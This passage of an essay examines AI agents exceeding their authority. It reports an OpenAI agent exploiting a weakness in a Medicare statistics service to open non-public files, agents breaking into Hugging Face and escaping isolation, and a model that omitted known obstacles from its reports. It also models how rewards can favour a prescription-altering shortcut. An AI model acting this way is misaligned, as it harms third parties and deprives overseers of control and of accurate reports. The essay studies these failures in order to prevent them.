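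Agents that consult the user seem more likely to stay within their authority. In the 286-task benchmark, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field. It doesn't prove that asking causes restraint, since a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also always available and never approved a forbidden action, whereas a busy nurse might approve anything to end the questions.

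Training can also lead agents to act without confirmation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observed this in tool-using agents trained with simulated users, and warns that it could harm people in real use.

### People outside the conversation

A user can object to an agent's mistake, but a patient affected by it may not know an agent was involved. In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), who all work at Google, propose human rights law as a source of criteria that would take such people into account.

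Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assessed each of 100 simulated agent failures under two sets of rules. One was based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and core human rights principles. The other, AIR 2024, compiles safety rules from eight government policies and sixteen corporate ones.

In one case, an agent searches for earlier inventions that resemble a new surgical suture. It misses one described in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the user can patent the design. Under AIR 2024, the assessment treated this as advice in a regulated industry and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. Under the human rights rules, it noted that a patent could keep an affordable medical device from the public, and suggested consulting clinical and legal experts and considering humanitarian licensing.

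Assessors following the human rights rules also had to consider whether the people affected were already at a disadvantage (vulnerability) and whether anyone could put the harm right afterwards (irremediability). Both would be useful in the pharmacy record. A patient too drowsy to question a tablet is more vulnerable than one who can read the label, and the harm from a fatal dose can't be put right.

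The researchers fairly call this a proof of concept, since they didn't train a model on the feedback and so haven't shown that it improves behaviour. Their article illustrates the difference between the two sets of rules with an example and gives no overall scores. It isn't clear that the longer list of concerns is better for the user, because neither recommendation, as described, tells the agent to search Japanese manuals more carefully. The researchers also leave open what an agent should do when rights conflict, and suggest rules that would refer the agent to case law instead of letting it weigh the rights itself.

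*UDHRBench* (2026) argues that alignment data should state explicitly that some rights can't be balanced against other considerations. Current preference training rewards answers that weigh both sides, but international law doesn't permit trade-offs over slavery or torture. In an agent record, such a right would belong with the conditions that no number of points can outweigh.

Concern for outsiders can lead an agent to overreach. An agent that worries about access to medicine may warn its user about the effects of a patent, but it would be acting without authority if it published the design to prevent the patent. The effect on others is a reason to ask, stop or report, and a record should make clear that it doesn't give the agent new powers.

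### Two events of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it couldn't get what it wanted by the normal route, it found a weakness in a Medicare statistics service and opened non-public files, which contained no individual patient records. OpenAI didn't notify the responsible agency until 10 September.

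OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have done this far sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Training on a refusal dataset would not have stopped the agent at the start, because the user's request was harmless. A useful training record would have specified that the agent could use only public sources, that it had to stop if a request was denied, and that "the figures aren't publicly available" was an acceptable result. The agency wasn't part of the conversation, so it couldn't have corrected the agent.

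In late September, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

Part of the problem seems to remain. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, which describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, especially agentic ones. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Grading only actions would miss this, as it would if the pharmacy agent correctly waited for the doctor but told the nurse that everything was under control.

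How often agents exceed their authorised scope also varies greatly with the test. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, is a weaker source. It describes other simulated security exercises in which GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 after the researchers stated the restrictions more explicitly. If those figures are right, much of the overreach came from unclear limits, and a developer could prevent it by writing down what the agent may do.

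### Do rewards and access limits matter more?

Someone could accept all of this and still think alignment data is a minor factor. They could argue that agents overreach because training on coding and other skills rewards them for finishing tasks, and that the reliable remedy is to control what agents can access.

The argument about rewards is easy to state with the pharmacy example. Suppose the permitted route gets the painkiller delivered by the end of the shift 70% of the time, because doctors don't always answer, while altering the prescription always works. If a delivery earns 1 point and nothing else counts, the permitted route earns 0.7 on average and the shortcut earns 1. If a grader notices the alteration with probability $q$ and deducts $\lambda$ points, training favours the permitted route only when

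$$0.7 > 1 - q\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q\lambda > 0.3.$$

A grader that detects half of the alterations would have to deduct more than 0.6 points for each one it detects. Without any deduction, every successful shortcut would teach the agent to ignore its alignment data. The finding that more capable models drift more fits this account, though it doesn't prove it. Kutasov and colleagues also think developers need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

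However, their own results suggest that gaps in safety data were largely responsible for the blackmail, although they didn't directly test the effect of capability training. An agent also doesn't have to overreach to be competent. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the benchmark's 286 tasks, but GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority more often.

The two sides also overlap. A rubric is alignment data that produces a reward, and in OpenAI's beneficial-trait study, a small share of such data in reinforcement learning changed behaviour on many other tests. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't show which of them matters more.

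OpenAI's conduct strongly supports the case for access limits. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. An agent that can't reach a Medicare server can't break into it, whatever its values. But the document also warns against relying on isolation alone, since agents had escaped it in July, and OpenAI expects alignment to become more important as models gain access to real systems.

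Limits on an agent must also let it do its job. Lan and colleagues point out that an assistant often needs broad access to a user's files, which mix appropriate and inappropriate information, and it may be impossible to separate the two strictly.

The hospital should take away the tool that edits prescriptions, which would prevent the bad trajectory more reliably and with less effort than any dataset. But the agent would still need to place orders and read charts, and it could still order ten times the usual dose against a valid prescription or tell the nurse that a delayed order was on its way. No permission setting can block these actions without also blocking the agent's work, so the hospital would have to train the agent to avoid them and check that it does.
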